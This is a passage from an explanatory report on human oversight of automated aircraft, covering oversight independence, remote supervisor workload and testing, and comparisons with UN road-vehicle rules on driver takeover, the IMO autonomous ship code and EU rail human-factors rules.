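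The value of an overseeing system depends on its independence from the AI flying the aircraft. Suppose the AI misjudges a dangerous situation once in 100,000 flights, and the overseeing system misses one such mistake in 1,000. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, a dangerous mistake gets through once in 100 million flights. If both rely on the same camera, and fog on the lens causes half of the AI's mistakes and also stops the overseeing system from catching them, one gets through about every 200,000 flights, so the overseeing system only about halves the risk.

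An applicant would therefore have to look for sensors, data and design assumptions that the AI shares with the system overseeing it. If the overseeing system also used machine learning, its training data might lack the same unusual situations as the AI's. Conventional software would avoid this problem, but could check only what its designers had written down. A human supervisor can also fail for the same reason as the AI, for example when both rely on the same foggy image, but the human may recognise that the image is foggy.

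Delegating oversight also leaves open who is responsible for a decision. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants this question about advanced automation. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Yi of the University of Hong Kong describes an air taxi that meets a thunderstorm over a city while its communications are failing and another aircraft is entering its path. The onboard AI, a remote operator and air traffic control might each have a claim to decide. Yi proposes that regulators specify in advance which decisions a machine may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency for people to review afterwards.

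Controllers have a similar concern about systems that take over when a pilot is incapacitated. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, asks in *ATM Consideration* (2026) who is then responsible for the aircraft's path. If the aircraft turns by itself, the controller has to move other traffic out of the way and cannot negotiate with a pilot. Tests of such a system should therefore include controllers as well as remote supervisors.

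### Someone who is rarely needed

Remote oversight keeps a person involved but may give them very little to do. Yi warns that people can carry formal responsibility for a flight they cannot really influence, because they learn of a problem too late, know too little about it or lack the controls to act. An applicant would have to show that its remote supervisors are not in this position.

The economics of remote supervision depend on one person looking after several aircraft. In a hypothetical example, a supervisor is responsible for ten aircraft, each of which needs help once every 100 flight hours on average. Alerts would come every ten hours on average, so about 45% of eight-hour shifts would pass without one. If each alert takes ten minutes to handle, the chance that another aircraft needs help during that time is only about 1.5%.

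The calculation assumes that the alerts are unrelated, but a line of thunderstorms or a failed data link could affect all ten aircraft at once. The applicant should test the worst plausible combination of alerts as well as the average workload. It should also test how the supervisor performs after several quiet shifts. The captains in the A320 simulator became tired and bored within an hour or two, even though each was responsible for only one aircraft and sat in its cockpit.

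When an alert comes, the supervisor has to find out what is happening on an aircraft they may not have looked at for hours. EASA's study did not test this, but the captains who returned to the A350 cockpit were in a somewhat similar position. Most said the aircraft's status pages made it easy to catch up. The captains also rated their own situation awareness higher than the pilots who had been there all along rated theirs. But some missed knowing what their colleague had done before they returned. They also had advantages a remote supervisor might lack: they had prepared the flight themselves, had been away for less than 45 minutes, and had a colleague to brief them.

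High self-ratings are weak evidence, so an applicant could ask supervisors specific questions after an alert, such as how much fuel is left and which airports are open, and check their answers against the facts.

The time available has to cover every step, including any delay in the data link. Suppose a supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice an alert, 70 seconds to understand it and 30 seconds to decide on a response, and the command takes another 5 seconds to reach the aircraft. The total of 125 seconds leaves a good margin if the aircraft can circle safely for ten minutes. If the aircraft needs a response within one minute, its maker should not present the supervisor as a safeguard for that situation. Average response times are also not enough evidence, because safety depends on the slowest responses, including those of a supervisor who has stepped away from the desk.

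In a remote control centre, unlike in a cockpit, the company can collect evidence by inserting simulated alerts into ordinary shifts without endangering anyone, as long as a real alert immediately replaces the simulation. If each of 30 supervisors had one unannounced test per week, the company would have 300 results in ten weeks. Because they come from the same 30 people, these results would not prove a failure rate below 1%. But they would show how people respond in the middle of a dull shift, which a simulator campaign can hardly reproduce.

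The tests would also make the shifts less dull. If supervisors respond well because they expect a test every week, the company has evidence only for an operation that includes weekly tests. The company would have to continue the tests in service, and the authority could make that a condition of approval.

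## How do road, rail and sea regulators set human-factors requirements?

Aviation rules leave the applicant to propose and justify how quickly a person will respond to an alert, while road vehicle rules fix some of these times in seconds. The most detailed road vehicle rules are UN regulations made under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals of vehicles and parts. The United States is not a member.

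### A car that drives itself until it needs help

UN Regulation No. 157 (R157) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways without further input from the driver. It is binding, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and the amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

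Drivers may look away from the road, for instance to watch a film on the car's display if national law permits, but they must remain available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must demand that the driver take over. It also checks that the driver is awake and able to respond, using signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two separate signs have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds, the car gives a warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it demands that the driver take over.

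The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and any film on the display stops. Within four seconds the car must escalate the warning, which must then include vibration unless the car is stationary. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may change lanes to reach a safer place if it can.

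The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. It keeps driving in the meantime and must still brake or swerve to avoid a collision. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds.

Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after the car has confirmed that they are available. If every step takes the maximum time, the car issues the demand after 45 seconds and begins to stop after 55 seconds at the earliest. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled almost two kilometres by then. In the 1971 simulator study mentioned earlier, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. But comparing these times overstates the car's advantage, because a confused driver who blinks and moves could pass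 its checks, while a colleague might notice the confusion.

### A car that the driver has to watch

UN Regulation No. 171 (R171) covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The original version requires the car to check both the driver's hands and where they are looking. It has been in force since 22 September 2024 and was published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The table shows the latest time for each step at speeds above 10 km/h.

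| | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the eyes are on the road | After 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 10 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
| Car begins to stop | 10 seconds after that | 10 seconds after that |
| Total | 25 to 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

A driver who keeps looking away also gets an instruction to take direct control, at most five seconds after the stronger request. If the car has to stop itself more than once, the driver cannot use the system for the rest of that journey.

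Five seconds is a long time to look away from the road. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The risk may be lower in a car with R171 assistance, which keeps steering and braking during the glance, but the regulation requires drivers to supervise because the car can miss things. At 130 km/h, the car travels 180 metres in five seconds.

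A driver can also look at the road while thinking about something else. According to the regulation, the monitoring cannot directly assess this "cognitive disengagement", and drivers may supervise the system less the better it works.

Regulators are extending what driver-assistance systems may do. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), amendments endorsed in January would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation and drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The UN working party sent these amendments to a vote in June 2026. The *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), on the vehicle-rules tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, records that China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. Norway worried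 that the changes would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

### Are ten seconds enough?

Most drivers in experiments take the wheel well within R157's ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a device or doing something that required them to look away.

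Some drivers take much longer than average to take over from an automated car. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a newspaper, but individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. Some drivers may have been slow because they saw no need to hurry. An R157 car could have started braking before the slowest of them responded.

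Drivers also need time to steer steadily again after taking the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, this took around 35 to 40 seconds from when the automation switched off. R157 allows the system to switch off as soon as the driver has taken hold of the wheel and shown one sign of attention, such as looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors. A driver who has been watching a film could do both within three seconds and be in charge of the car before realising that the lane ahead is closed.

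The ten-second minimum therefore protects drivers who respond slowly but does little for those who respond quickly without understanding the situation. The Lion Air captain likewise reacted quickly without knowing what was wrong. One remedy is for the car to reduce its steering support gradually after the handover, which R157 permits but does not require.

### The global regulation on automated driving

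In June 2026 the UN vehicle forum approved common rules for automated driving systems, including those in cars without a driver. One of the rules' two legal forms is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the forum established this regulation on 24 June, with China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among those in favour. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start a process to bring some or all of it into national law.

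The second, UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

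Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, describes a shift away from prescriptive rules and fixed numbers towards a "safety case", a structured argument in which the manufacturer shows that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service.

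This brings road regulation closer to aviation regulation, which also has difficulty deciding how much testing is enough. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as sufficient testing of the fall-back response, used when the system can no longer continue normally. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they test and how many, but removes references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This is a missed opportunity because drivers are much easier to recruit than airline crews, and a car company could realistically test the 299 drivers needed to show a failure rate below 1% in a given scenario.

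### Ships: someone stays responsible

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* reports that it will stay voluntary for at least two years so countries can try it before IMO makes it binding. The code is "goal-based", meaning it sets the outcomes a ship must achieve and leaves the designer to show how.

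According to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026), the IMO's code keeps the master responsible overall for the ship at all times, even when not on board. This principle assigns responsibility to a person, whereas the road regulation R157 specifies what the car must do if the driver does not respond.

Aviation could use an equally clear answer on who is responsible for an aircraft without a pilot on board. But naming a responsible person does not show that the person can do the job, so a shipping company would still need trials with masters ashore, as an airline would with remote supervisors. Ships on the open sea often have minutes to deal with a developing conflict, so the shipping trials would provide little evidence about an aircraft that needs a response within one minute.

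### Railways: the operator has to manage human factors

In the EU, train operators need a safety certificate and the companies that run the tracks need a safety authorisation. Regulation (EU) 2018/762, which is binding and has applied since June 2019, requires both to show a systematic approach to human and organisational factors. They need a strategy, suitable expertise and recognised methods, and must address risks from equipment, tasks, working conditions and how the company is organised.

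This requirement applies to the organisation that uses the equipment, while 25.1302 applies to the company that designs it. A railway that introduces an AI tool for dispatchers would have to consider staffing and shift patterns as well as the display. As with air traffic providers, an operator with a good process can still buy a badly designed product.

The railway approach would suit European air traffic control, where authorities already certify and supervise service providers. Adding a similar duty to the providers' existing obligations would require them to consider human factors before introducing an AI tool, while design requirements would still apply.

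European railways also use a timed threshold. If a train driver does not use any controls for a set period, the train gives a warning and then brakes. The operator can set this period to between 5 and 60 seconds. This works because stopping a train is usually safe.

### What could aviation borrow?

The strongest argument for thresholds is that anyone can check them. A test laboratory can establish with little more than a stopwatch whether a car escalated its warning within four seconds, and every manufacturer has to meet the same limit. Compliance with aviation's main human-factors rule can't be established with the same certainty.

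But a poor design can meet a threshold. For example, a hypothetical car could issue its takeover demand with a faint icon and a chime that resembles the low-fuel warning, then vibrate the seat after four seconds and start to brake after ten. It meets the timing requirements, but drivers may spend most of the ten seconds wondering what is wrong. R157 does require loud, clear signals and a "logical and intuitive" procedure, but deciding whether a design meets those requirements takes some of the same judgement that assessors use in aviation.

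People can also trust a number more than its evidence supports, as happened with the three-second assumption about pilots before the 737 MAX accidents. An aviation authority would repeat this mistake if it copied R157's ten seconds, because the experiments on that figure involved people driving cars.

Drivers also get less training than airline pilots, who train on the specific aircraft and have to pass regular checks. A driver may never open the manual, and R171 acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the information they receive. Road regulators therefore have to assume that drivers know little and require the car to monitor them continuously. Aviation regulators can expect more of pilots, although trained professional pilots still followed false alerts in the automation bias experiments.

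The gaze limits would work badly in a cockpit. R171 does not count looking at the dashboard as watching the road, but a pilot flying in cloud has to look at the instruments. An eye tracker might detect sleep, but a simple five-second rule could not establish whether a pilot was paying attention to the right thing.

Drivers and pilots also have different amounts of time to respond. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and can then stop within about 165 metres at the normal braking limit. A crew in cruise often has longer to think, but the aircraft cannot stop, so if nobody responds, the automation has to keep flying and eventually land. An aviation equivalent of the minimum risk manoeuvre would therefore be far harder to build, and the applicant would have to prove that it worked in bad weather and with failed equipment.

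Aviation could still adopt the principle behind that manoeuvre, that a lack of response should lead to the safest available outcome. The diversion system described earlier does the opposite, because it counts thirty seconds without a response as permission to turn the aircraft. Under R157's principle, it would keep to the cleared route and alert the crew more insistently. An authority could make the principle a fixed requirement for any system with a timer, and use simulator trials to judge whether crews notice the alert and understand what they need to decide.
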